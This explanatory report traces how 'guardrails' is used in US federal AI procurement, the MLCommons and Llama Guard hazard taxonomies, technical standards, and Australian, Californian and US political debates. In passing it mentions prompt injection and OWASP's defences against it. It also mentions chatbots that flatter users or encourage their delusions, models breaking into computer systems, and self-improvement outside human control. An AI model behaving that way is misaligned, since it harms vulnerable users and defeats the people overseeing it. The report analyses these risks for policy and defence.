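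The change from "ensure" to "reasonable efforts" also shifted the clause's focus from results to effort. A contractor whose model gets ten questions in 1,000 wrong can now argue that it made reasonable efforts to prevent errors. The government has less need to win that argument than before, because it can suspend the model whenever it likes.

The coalition's suggestions show how easily a supplier could offer the wrong kind of evidence. The June draft let a contractor show due diligence by passing the clause's duties on to its suppliers or getting signed statements from them. The coalition replied that the big AI companies do neither for individual customers. It proposed accepting documents that these companies already publish, such as SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and FedRAMP authorisations. All three mainly concern the security of data and systems, so they are reasonable evidence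 for the clause's many rules on government data, but they wouldn't show whether a model was accurate or unbiased. The final clause also lets a contractor rely on its own documented efforts to check its subcontractors, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

Both drafts of the clause were also stricter about reporting security problems. A contractor had 72 hours to report an incident, as a federal information security law defines the term, and had to send daily updates until it was over, but had seven days to report weaker guardrails or less truthful answers. If a chatbot told a citizen to miss a tax deadline, that error might not count as an incident. The coalition asked GSA to define incidents specific to AI, though its main aim was to avoid duplicate reports.

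### Truth, neutrality and the White House memo

GSA's requirement of truth and neutrality came from the White House. On December 11, 2025, a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend money, told agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The memo covers existing contracts as well as new ones. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) used "guardrails" in its headline for these rules, which restrict what agencies can buy rather than what the AI does.

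Both principles concern results, and the standard harm filters address neither principle. Amazon's check of answers against source documents might help with truth if an agency supplied the right documents, but it wouldn't detect a document's political slant.

Suppliers can also comply with the memo through disclosure. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A vendor that publishes its chatbot's instructions might meet that condition even if some readers find the instructions biased. GSA's March draft, which was meant to implement the memo, left out this exception and so was stricter than the memo.

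Agencies have passed the two principles on to their purchasing staff. In May 2026 guidance, the Department of Energy (2026) explained that agencies must include the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) treated disclosure as the main new burden on suppliers. A company bidding for such an order therefore needs documents about how its model behaves, and a product page that lists guardrails would not be enough.

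### Buyers with less power than the government

Most companies that buy AI can't dictate terms as GSA does. A bank choosing a chatbot might send suppliers a questionnaire with the item "Does your product have guardrails against harmful content?" A supplier that rents a model from Azure with the default filters on could truthfully answer yes. The bank still wouldn't know whether the chatbot gives bad pension advice, because the question is only about whether guardrails exist, and the default filters don't check pension advice.

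The bank could instead ask how the chatbot handled 1,000 real questions from its customers, how many replies contained wrong advice, and how many legitimate questions it refused. The supplier might not know, but admitting that it hasn't measured this would still be more useful to the bank than a list of features.

In the blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers borrow part of GSA's structure for their own contracts, without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. Zava argues that notice of a change is of little use unless the buyer can test the replacement. To allow such testing, GSA's March draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies use the old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one.

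With that right, the bank could put its 1,000 questions to both versions and compare the answers. If the old version gave wrong advice 12 times and the new one 40 times, the bank could delay the switch or ask for a fix, whether the cause was the model's training, an instruction or a filter.

A right to test new models might not cover a change to the filter alone, so the bank would need the contract to mention changes to the safeguards too. GSA's wording on notice of weaker "safety guardrails" is a possible starting point, but it would need to be broadened because the bank would also want notice of a stricter filter that had begun to block customers' ordinary questions.

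## Guardrails in technical standards

A bank that can't test a supplier's chatbot with its own questions might rely on a published grade instead. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, provides one for general-purpose chatbots. It sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts that invite dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers, and grades the replies on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. The prompts cover 12 categories of harm, including violent crimes, hate and privacy. Researchers call such a list of harms a hazard taxonomy, whether it is part of a benchmark or a filter.

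If enough companies adopt the same taxonomy, it determines in practice which answers count as unsafe. MLCommons wants companies to share a taxonomy, and *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) names an international standard for hazards as one of the project's aims.

### Why a filter maker adopts someone else's list

Google Research's *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* compares safety tests with the speed tests for computer hardware, which aligned "research, engineering, and even marketing across an entire industry". MLCommons grew out of a group that ran speed tests for AI systems.

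Filter makers have a more specific motive, because a filter built around a common test's categories starts with an advantage once buyers accept that test. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the documentation for one of its filters, points out that a filter should do best on test data that follow the filter's own policy. Rivals then have a reason to copy the test's categories. Meta hoped that adopting MLCommons' list would "drive adoption of industry standards".

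### From MLCommons to Meta to Cloudflare

Meta's first Llama Guard, released in December 2023, sorted text into six categories that Meta had devised. Four months later, MLCommons published 13 categories and tests for seven of them. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 outside experts from civil society. The paper compares the seven tested categories with 17 other lists, ten of which came from "safety filters", including Llama Guard and filters from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

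MLCommons considered the existing lists unsuitable and wrote its own definitions, many of them based on acts that are crimes in most countries. Microsoft's filters had counterparts for only three of the seven categories, and Llama Guard's "criminal planning" was so broad that it overlapped with five.

Borrowing in the other direction is easier to prove. On April 18, Meta (2024) said that Llama Guard 2 was based on the "recently announced classification from MLCommons". Llama Guard 3, released that July, used all 13 MLCommons categories and added one for abuse of tools that run code. Some of Meta's definitions repeat MLCommons' almost word for word. For example, both define the elections category as incorrect information about matters such as the "time, place, or manner of voting".

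MLCommons' paper came out the same month as Llama Guard 2, which left Meta little time to train a filter on the published list, so Meta's staff had probably worked from drafts. Two Meta employees, Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine, co-wrote both the original Llama Guard paper and the MLCommons paper.

Cloudflare then built a product on Meta's filter. In *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, Liao gives the example of a user who types, "Teach me how to steal company data without being detected". Cloudflare's software runs the request through Llama Guard 3, blocks it and logs the code S2. In Meta's documentation, S2 stands for non-violent crimes, the second category on MLCommons' list.

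| When | Text or product | What it took from the others |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Llama Guard | Nothing from MLCommons; the six categories were Meta's |
| April 2024 | MLCommons' first benchmark | A comparison with Llama Guard's categories and 16 other lists; Llama Guard as the judge of answers |
| April 2024 | Llama Guard 2 | MLCommons' list |
| July 2024 | Llama Guard 3 | MLCommons' 13 categories, plus one from Meta |
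| December 2024 | AILuminate | Llama Guard and rival filters as candidate judges |
| After July 2024 | Cloudflare's Guardrails | Llama Guard 3 and its categories |

Two products that share categories may still give different protection. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* warns that the underlying model may change. In a newer version of the manual, Cloudflare explains that on one of its interfaces, Guardrails logs harmful content in streamed replies but still lets the user see it.

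### When the filter marks the exam

MLCommons used the first Llama Guard to grade the answers in its 2024 benchmark. In a sample of 660 answers that Llama Guard had flagged as unsafe, human annotators disagreed with the filter on 46%. Liao nevertheless cites MLCommons' use of Llama Guard as a point in its favour.

Using a commercial company's filter as the judge makes a benchmark circular. If a company filters its chatbot's answers with Llama Guard and the benchmark also grades them with Llama Guard, the judge will probably miss any unsafe answer that the filter missed, and the chatbot could get a nearly perfect score. The 2024 benchmark avoided this by testing chatbots without added filters.

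For AILuminate, MLCommons replaced the single judge with several models. It keeps their identities secret so that nobody can get a perfect score for an imperfect product by using the judges as a filter. The candidate judges included filters from Meta, Google and Nvidia. Shaona Ghosh, the first author of the AILuminate report, works at Nvidia and helped develop that company's filter.

### Who sat in the working group

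Most of the large companies that sell guardrail products took part. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the organisations whose staff have collaborated in the group, alongside universities, national laboratories and consultancies. Peter Mattson, a Google engineer, is president of MLCommons and one of the group's chairs. Anyone may join the group. Its members chose the hazards by consensus, according to Ghosh and colleagues.

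The cloud vendors did not adopt the resulting taxonomy in their own guardrail products. Amazon still has six harm categories and Microsoft four, and neither set matches MLCommons'. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, describes the MLCommons taxonomy as a reference point for several leading laboratories, but notes that many organisations still use their own definitions. The documented links therefore show Meta and MLCommons influencing each other, and both influencing Cloudflare. They are weaker evidence that Amazon, Microsoft or Google set the standard.

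MLCommons' name has also become attached to hazard categories it didn't write. Mozilla.ai's catalogue entry for *Llama Guard* refers to a "14-category MLCommons hazard taxonomy", although Meta added the fourteenth category and MLCommons has since cut its own list to 12. Nvidia, which offers Llama Guard 4 to developers, more accurately describes the filter's categories as based on MLCommons' taxonomy with one addition.

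### Right answers that fail and wrong ones that pass

MLCommons cut its categories from 13 to 12 by merging elections into "specialized advice", which also covers finance, health and law. This changed what counts as a bad answer. In the 2024 definition, a statement about voting was hazardous if it was incorrect. AILuminate's annotators instead check whether the chatbot gave advice and, if so, whether it included a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. They have to ignore whether the advice appears to be true.

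Suppose the polls in a town close at 7 p.m. and a voter asks a chatbot about the closing time.

| The chatbot's answer | 2024 definition | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| "7 p.m." | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| "7 p.m., but check with the election office" | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| "8 p.m." | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| "8 p.m., but check with the election office" | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

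The same rule applies to pensions. A chatbot can tell a customer to put all their savings into gold and pass, as long as it also suggests talking to a financial adviser, but it fails if it gives sound advice without a disclaimer.

Ghosh and colleagues don't explain this rule, but it has an obvious practical reason. Meta concedes that its filter may lack the up-to-date facts needed to judge statements about elections, whereas a model can spot a disclaimer by reading the answer. The rule also has some merit, because a voter who follows the suggestion to check will find out the right time. Even so, it is good evidence for a version of the narrowing claim, because the definition used to depend on whether an answer was true and now depends on how it is worded, in a benchmark that software has to score.

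MLCommons acknowledges the benchmark's limits. Vidgen and colleagues wrote that it did not evaluate the safety of models "in general", and Ghosh and colleagues state that the taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". Bias is still only a possible future category, so a biased hiring assistant could get a high grade. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the makers of the 2024 version had found problems that could give people "a false sense of safety", and that more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them for AILuminate. For example, the 2024 version didn't count wrongly refused questions, so a chatbot that refused to answer anything would have got a perfect score.

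### From "AI Safety" to "AI Risk and Reliability"

The MLCommons group was called the AI Safety Working Group when it published its April 2024 benchmark. By December, when it launched AILuminate, it had become the AI Risk and Reliability working group (AIwire, 2024). In its description of the group, MLCommons gives no reason for the new name.

The new name was in use before the president took office, so the Trump administration's dislike of the word "safety" doesn't explain the change well, although members could have anticipated the shift in politics. The new name also suits the benchmark better. Ghosh and colleagues ask readers to treat the results "strictly as system-level risk and reliability measurements", which is a more modest claim than saying a chatbot is safe.

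The work itself seems to have changed little. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* still describes the group's products as "AI safety benchmarks". In the older description, MLCommons' *AI Safety Working Group*, the group hoped to support "risk-based policy regulation"; the newer one replaces "regulation" with "negotiation". MLCommons also publishes a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, so it measures safety and security separately.

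Two other bodies later dropped "safety" from their names. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that this network of government bodies became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) removed the word from the name of its AI Safety Consortium. According to The National (2026), NIST wanted to reflect "newly expanded goals", including AI innovation and adoption, and to carry out President Trump's AI action plan. Unlike MLCommons' change, NIST's therefore had a stated political purpose. The consortium now has six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI, and FedScoop reports that it will keep some of its earlier work.

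### What four standards ask for

MLCommons' benchmark is voluntary. Companies also follow documents from official standards bodies, governments and professional communities, in which filtering is a much smaller part of AI safety.

| Text | Content filtering | What else it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile (2024) | A suggestion | Testing before release, records of where content came from, checks on suppliers, disclosure of incidents |
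| OWASP's list of risks for language model applications (2025 edition) | A recommended defence | Limits on what a model can access, human approval for risky actions, tests by attackers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Absent from its list of controls | A management system with risk and impact assessments, assigned responsibilities and audits |
| The EU code's safety and security chapter (2025) | An example of a safety measure | Risk assessment, decisions on whether risk is acceptable, protection against theft, reports to regulators |

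NIST's profile, AI 600-1, is voluntary guidance that names 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. One action is to install content filters that use rules or machine learning to flag problematic inputs and outputs, which is a fair description of a guardrail product. Another is to regularly review "security and safety guardrails", including why the organisation first judged the system safe to deploy, so "guardrails" here could easily include more than software.

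NIST's list of risks differs a lot from MLCommons'. It includes environmental damage and overreliance on AI, which no filter category covers. The same week NIST published the profile, Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) described the company as working with NIST and MLCommons towards "common definitions". NIST did not adopt the list Meta was using, even though Meta had access to both organisations.

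OWASP, a nonprofit community for software security, comes closest to using "guardrail" as the vendors do. Its entry on leaks of a chatbot's standing instructions recommends guardrails outside the model, in the form of an independent system that inspects the output. OWASP also cites a vendor's text, Nvidia's guidelines for NeMo Guardrails, but in the reading list for a different entry, on giving a model too much power to act. Security experts were recommending independent checks long before anyone sold AI guardrails, so OWASP's recommendation may not have come from the vendors.

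Most of OWASP's advice also goes beyond checking text. OWASP recommends defending against prompt injection, the first risk on its list, by filtering inputs and outputs, giving the model as few permissions as possible, and having a person approve dangerous actions. A bank's chatbot without access to other customers' accounts can't reveal their balances, even if a thief's instructions get past the filter.

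ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, and independent auditors can certify companies against it. The organisation has to set a policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities and review its own performance. An annex lists 38 controls, none of which is a content filter, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. A bank might decide to buy a content filter after assessing its risks, but customers couldn't tell from its certificate whether it had.

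The EU's code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers must take suitable safety measures, but they can choose which. The chapter's examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse requests, and giving other companies tools to reduce the risks. A guardrail product could count as such a tool. However, the chapter covers severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and developers must also assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable before they release the model.

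The chapter puts safety measures and protection against theft of the model under separate commitments. It also has little to do with the bank, which doesn't develop such a model. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, noted after a workshop with MLCommons that the draft code focused on model providers, although participants thought everyone in the supply chain should share responsibility for testing.

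### Standards as a sales argument

Vendors can influence how companies understand a standard without changing its text. Liao cites both OWASP's list and the AI Act as reasons to buy Cloudflare's Guardrails. But a content filter provides none of the risk management, data governance or technical documentation in Liao's own summary of the Act. The product's logs might help with record keeping, which the summary also includes.

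Cloudflare's Guardrails also matched OWASP's list only in part. At launch, the company was still planning protection against prompt injection, the best-known attack and the first risk on the list. A customer who bought Guardrails because of OWASP's warnings would have received a filter for hazardous content but still needed a defence against prompt injection.

Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* describes a second product built on Llama Guard and presents blocking toxic prompts as in line with OWASP's list. Its example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began repeating racist messages after users bombarded it with them. OWASP does warn about harmful data that corrupts a model. But a bank's chatbot that doesn't learn from its conversations can't fail the way Tay did, so the argument is weaker for the bank.

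These posts support a limited form of the claim that vendors shape what industry means by AI safety. The standards cover many ways of managing risk, and a vendor emphasises the ones its product can provide. A manager who reads only the vendor's account may think that filtering is most of what a standard requires.

### The call for a standard vocabulary

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) is a research agenda that drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. One of its proposals is a standard vocabulary for AI security and related ideas such as safety, control and alignment. The proposal ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance, so the experts apparently valued clearer terms mainly for their low cost.

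Gekker and colleagues give "AI security" as an example of the problem, since some people use it to mean protecting AI systems from hackers and others use it to mean the effects of advanced AI on national security. They suggest a glossary that records competing definitions, surveys of how different groups use each term, and tests of whether new definitions help people understand. NIST has already published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and defences against them, but it covers only part of the field.

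They use "guardrails" to explain one of their examples of an unclear term, writing that "control" can mean "a specific set of guardrails for artificial general intelligence", but they don't include "guardrail" itself among those examples. A reader who doesn't know whether guardrails are software, training or rules for staff would learn little from that explanation.

The agenda also recommends technical standards that cover both accidents and attacks across the whole system. Its authors warn that isolated controls can create "false confidence", a fair criticism of anyone who relies on a filter alone. Some of them disclose that they would benefit from stricter standards. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and another co-founded a startup that makes tools for monitoring agents.

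Gekker and colleagues also warn that standardising terms too early can suppress useful differences of opinion. Another risk is that products keep using outdated definitions. MLCommons changed its list's treatment of elections within eight months, but Llama Guard 3 and products built on it still use the old definition. A committee that defined "guardrail" in 2023 might well have described a check on text and left out the checks on agents' actions that Amazon and Microsoft have since added.

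## Guardrails in legislation and political debate

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum (2025) argue that politicians who promise "guardrails" for AI are using the wrong metaphor. A guardrail on a road stays where it was built and needs nobody to watch it. Coglianese and Crum would prefer "leashes", meaning laws that make companies continually manage the risks of their own AI systems.

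A politician who calls a law a guardrail could mean a fixed barrier, a duty on managers, or the kind of software that Amazon and Microsoft sell. Only the last would suggest that the vendors' meaning had spread.

### Barriers and leashes

Coglianese, a law professor, and Crum, a computer scientist, use "guardrail" for a rule that sets in advance what a company may do or what result it must achieve. The simplest kind is a ban, such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Another guardrail is an EU rule on the "statistical properties" of the data that companies use to train certain AI systems.

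Such a rule works only if the regulator already knows which actions are safe. Coglianese and Crum doubt that regulators can know this for AI, because its uses range from driving cars to screening for cancer and recommending films, and companies keep changing it and finding new uses for it. A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it was written to prevent. Suppose a regulator forbids lenders from giving their models an applicant's race. A model could still reject everyone from certain districts. If 80% of applicants from one racial group live in those districts, but only 20% from another do, the model will reject the first group at four times the rate of the second.

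A leash rule would instead require the lender to repeatedly look for harms like this one, fix them and check whether the fixes worked, keeping records that an auditor could inspect. Lawyers call this management-based regulation. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which it reduced toxic pollution in some American states and illness from contaminated food. But bad advice from chatbots is harder to count than pollution or food poisoning, so a regulator would have more trouble telling whether an AI company's plan was working.

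An example from Coglianese and Crum shows how a leash can fail. In 2018, a self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't identify her, and the human driver who was meant to take over was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have called for more testing at night. They also accept that companies can "go through the motions" of managing risk, so someone has to audit them.

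Laws that people call guardrails often already work like leashes, in that they require ongoing oversight of AI systems. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, but for high-risk systems it requires risk management as a "continuous iterative process". President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded, led to instructions that federal agencies assess the effects of their AI systems and test them at least once a year. The dispute is therefore more about what to call these laws than about what they should contain.

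Guardrail products don't fit the road metaphor very well either. A bank that uses Amazon's filters has to keep testing them because AWS updates the classifiers, so the filters still need the kind of continuing oversight that Coglianese and Crum compare to a leash. They expect companies under leash rules to install guardrails of their own, and a content filter could be one of them.

### A debate about false assurance

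The staff at dxw who wanted to drop the word "guardrails" worried about what clients would infer from it. An engineer can usually see the damage to a failed motorway barrier and find out where it gave way, but a filter or a written instruction may fail without visible signs, and nobody knows in advance how likely a failure is. These staff preferred to discuss AI as they would any other software, in terms of threats, how much risk the client will accept and the cost of each control.

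Their colleagues replied that physical guardrails aren't perfect either, since people can climb over balcony rails and motorway barriers corrode, sometimes without warning. They also thought it was too late to change a word everyone was using. Both sides agreed that the agency should explain the risks openly, whatever it called the controls.

Neither side offered evidence of how clients understand the word "guardrail", but it would be easy to collect. Researchers could describe the same filter to two groups of managers, calling it a "guardrail" for one and a "filter" for the other, and ask how many of 100 harmful messages they expect to get through. If the "guardrail" group gave a much lower number, the word would be creating false assurance.

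### Australia's ten guardrails

Australia is the best test of the influence claim, because its government officially called its AI rules "guardrails". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) set out ten guardrails for every organisation that develops or uses AI. The table applies them to a bank whose chatbot might give bad pension advice.

| Guardrail | What the bank might do | Would a guardrail product do it? |
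|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Put someone in charge of AI and train staff | No |
| 2. Risk management | Work out who could lose money through bad advice, and review this regularly | No, though the bank might buy one to reduce a risk |
| 3. Protection of systems and data | Secure customers' records and check where data came from | Partly, with filters for personal data and prompt attacks |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Set a standard the chatbot must meet before launch, then watch for changes | Partly, by recording what the filters find |
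| 5. Human oversight | Make sure an employee can step in | No |
| 6. Telling users | Tell customers that they are talking to an AI system | No |
| 7. Challenges | Let customers dispute what the chatbot told them | No |
| 8. Openness between companies | Find out from suppliers how the model works and what its risks are | No |
| 9. Records | Keep an inventory of AI systems and evidence of compliance | Partly, through logs |
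| 10. Engagement with the people affected | Ask customers about their needs and look for bias | No |

The wording of the ten guardrails doesn't mention filters, and a bank that bought every check Amazon sells would still have to do most of the work of meeting them. Nearly all of them are what Coglianese and Crum call leashes. Under them, an organisation sets up a process and decides for itself what that process should find and fix.

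Australia therefore used the same word as the vendors but with a different meaning. The government worked "in close consultation with industry" on the standard, so vendors had a chance to influence it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources focused the first version on organisations that use AI rather than those that develop it, because it heard during the consultation that the organisations using AI needed guidance most. But the department says it chose the standard's technical language to match international standards. Several of the ten guardrails, such as accountability and risk management, resemble the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001.

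The shared name could still cause confusion. The standard's advice on buying AI suggests using contracts to make suppliers follow the guardrails, and a supplier might take "guardrails" to mean content filters.

### From guardrails to practices

On October 21, 2025, the Australian government replaced the ten guardrails with six "essential practices". *Australia launches new AI guidance*, a note by the law firm White & Case, lists them as deciding who is accountable, understanding impacts, managing risks, sharing information, testing and monitoring, and maintaining human control. Complaints and records no longer have their own headings. The government attributed the change to rapid shifts in technology and governance, and to feedback from industry.

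White & Case found the new guidance more prescriptive than the old. That brought it slightly closer to Coglianese and Crum's definition of a guardrail, just as the government stopped using the word. Microsoft had adopted the word a few months earlier, when it put its content filters under the heading "Guardrails & controls". If vendors had been setting the government's vocabulary, one might expect the government to have kept the word.

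Australia had also planned to make guardrails compulsory for high-risk AI. A proposals paper in September 2024 contained the same first nine guardrails, but the tenth would have required organisations to assess and certify that they complied with the others. The government considered amending existing laws, passing a framework law or writing a new AI-specific act.

*From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* (Dogan Kosterit, 2026) reports that the Australian government's proposal drew more than 300 responses, and that industry argued compulsory guardrails could harm productivity and innovation. In December 2025, the government decided not to go ahead with them "at this time". Its National AI Plan relies on voluntary guidance and existing laws that apply to any technology. It also promises an AI Safety Institute, a name that Britain and the United States had abandoned earlier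 that year.

The Business Council of Australia supported the plan. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, welcomed the retreat from mandatory guardrails because it thought they could have stifled innovation. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation and governance, objected that "safety needs to lead, not follow."

The Productivity Commission's objection is a problem for Coglianese and Crum, who criticise guardrails for blocking innovation and recommend leashes because these leave companies room to explore. The rules that Australia dropped were mostly leashes, yet opponents still called them a threat to innovation. The name "guardrails" may have made the rules sound more rigid than they were, but it is at least as likely that businesses disliked the cost of compulsory assessments and records and would have objected under any name.

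The consultation is good evidence that companies helped stop a law, but not that they changed what "guardrail" meant to the officials who had drafted the law.

### Laws on companion chatbots

The product meaning of "guardrail" is easier to find in laws about chatbots and suicide. Coglianese and Crum accept that a fixed rule can make sense for a narrow, well-understood risk. They imagine a rule requiring a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with a crisis line's details.

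California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing social or emotional conversation. A company may not offer one unless it has a "protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. New York has a similar law, which requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect such thoughts and refer the user for help.

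To comply with California's law, a company has to recognise certain messages from users and keep certain text out of the replies. A guardrail product does nearly the same thing, but the law's operative words are "protocol" and "preventing". Governor Gavin Newsom used "guardrails" to mean laws when he signed the bill, warning that "without real guardrails" technology could "exploit, mislead, and endanger our kids". A search for "guardrails" would therefore find his statement but could miss the clause that comes closest to describing a guardrail product.

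The vendors' products would make it easier to comply. Microsoft's filters include a category for self-harm, but Amazon's six standard categories do not cover it, so an Amazon customer would have to define it as a forbidden topic and put the crisis line's number in the prepared refusal. Neither product would be enough to satisfy the law, which also requires companies to publish their protocols and, from July 2027, to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

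California's SB 243 is a good example of the product's function being written into law, but it is poor evidence of vendors' influence because the obvious explanations for its wording don't involve them. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, campaigned for the bill, and search engines had for years displayed crisis lines in response to searches about suicide.

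Regulators who respond to harmful outputs often ask for more than a filter. In December 2025, dozens of American state attorneys general wrote to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They called for safeguards including independent audits and incident-reporting procedures. A filter might catch a reply that encourages suicide, but flattery is harder to detect one message at a time, because a reply such as "You're right" is dangerous in only a few conversations.

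### What AI companies ask governments for

Some of the best-known policy proposals from vendors use ideas other than the product meaning, even though such proposals would be the natural place to promote it to governments. In May 2023, Microsoft published a plan for governing AI that called for "safety brakes" on systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid. These brakes would let people slow or stop a whole system, whereas a content filter blocks a single piece of text.

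Anthropic, which sells its models directly and through the cloud vendors, comes closer to the vendors' language but uses "guardrails" in a different sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive describes the company's mission as including "strong safeguards" against misuse and advocacy for "appropriate societal guardrails" (Amodei, 2026). He uses "safeguards" for what a developer builds and "guardrails" for what society imposes.

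Amodei's essay came out on November 30, 2026, and proposes five elements for a law on the most advanced models:

- **Risk assessments**, which developers would have to carry out.
- **Testing and audits** of the models.
- **Embedded evaluators**, outside experts with much the same access as the company's employees.
- **Speed limits** to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in charge.
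- **Pacing**, or controlling how fast the most advanced models develop.

The proposals would give the government power to block risky training and could make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In Coglianese and Crum's terms, the assessments and audits are leashes, while a compulsory wait is a guardrail in the full sense because it would stop every company at the same point. None of the five resembles a check on a chatbot's replies. A model helping to design its successor may have no customer messages for a filter to read.

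Anthropic has an interest in these rules because they would require its competitors to take steps that Anthropic says it has already begun to take. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

### "I don't mind guardrails"

In statements during the same months, Trump used the word "guardrails" but proposed almost no measures. In Ireland on September 13, he told reporters, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that", and gave no details (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)). By September 24, he was saying that China and the United States both opposed changing how they handle AI, and he called the Department of Justice America's guardrail. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarized this as opposition to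 "AI guardrails".

The same day, *Fortune* used the word differently in its headline *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), which referred to the first AI dialogue between the two governments. According to Amodei, the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can stop a misunderstanding between the governments, but it doesn't restrict any model or company.

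In November, Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails", but said he did not want regulation to leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) interpreted this as some openness to safeguards, though their level remained unclear. His comparison with China suggests that he meant government restrictions, which he said China lacked, rather than something like a bank's content filters, which have no bearing on competition between the two countries.

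The administration had already backed detailed measures without relying on the word. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the president's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
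2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

This is close to Coglianese and Crum's idea of a leash and covers much more than content. The first layer includes cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into computer systems without anyone intending it. But the accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also summarised its terms as "police yourselves". Coglianese and Crum warn that companies' efforts can slip without a regulator's oversight. Under the accord, outside auditors can report a problem to a company's board, but no public authority has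 to act on it.

The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. None came from Amazon or Microsoft, two of the largest sellers of guardrail products.

### Who borrowed the word from whom

People were calling for AI guardrails as a matter of policy before the first well-known AI product with that name was on the market, which suggests that politicians didn't get the term from AI vendors. Coglianese and Crum cite legal scholars who used "guardrails" in other areas of regulation in 2020 and 2022. They also cite "Generative AI needs guardrails, not a pause", which the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit, published on April 4, 2023. Nvidia launched NeMo Guardrails three weeks later.

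It is more likely that Nvidia and participants in the policy debate each applied the familiar image of a road guardrail to their own work than that Nvidia copied the debate. Three weeks is a short time to name and release a product, and AWS had been selling guardrails for cloud accounts since 2018.

American politicians also tended to make clear that they meant law. In October 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer called for "government-imposed guardrails", where "government-imposed" would be redundant if everyone already understood guardrails to be laws. A few months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded "significant guardrails" for algorithms at a hearing on Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover. An insurer's algorithm can wrongly deny someone treatment without producing any offensive text, so Warren is very unlikely to have meant a content filter.

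The two meanings have mixed since then. In 2024, the consulting firm McKinsey published an explainer that began with highway barriers and then defined AI guardrails as systems that keep a company's AI tools in line with the organisation's "standards, policies, and values", which is essentially the product meaning. Coglianese and Crum quote the passage in a footnote to help explain what "guardrails" implies about regulation, then give their own definition. McKinsey isn't a cloud vendor, but a legislator's aide who looked up "AI guardrails" before drafting a bill could easily find the same explainer and conclude that the term means software that enforces a company's own rules.
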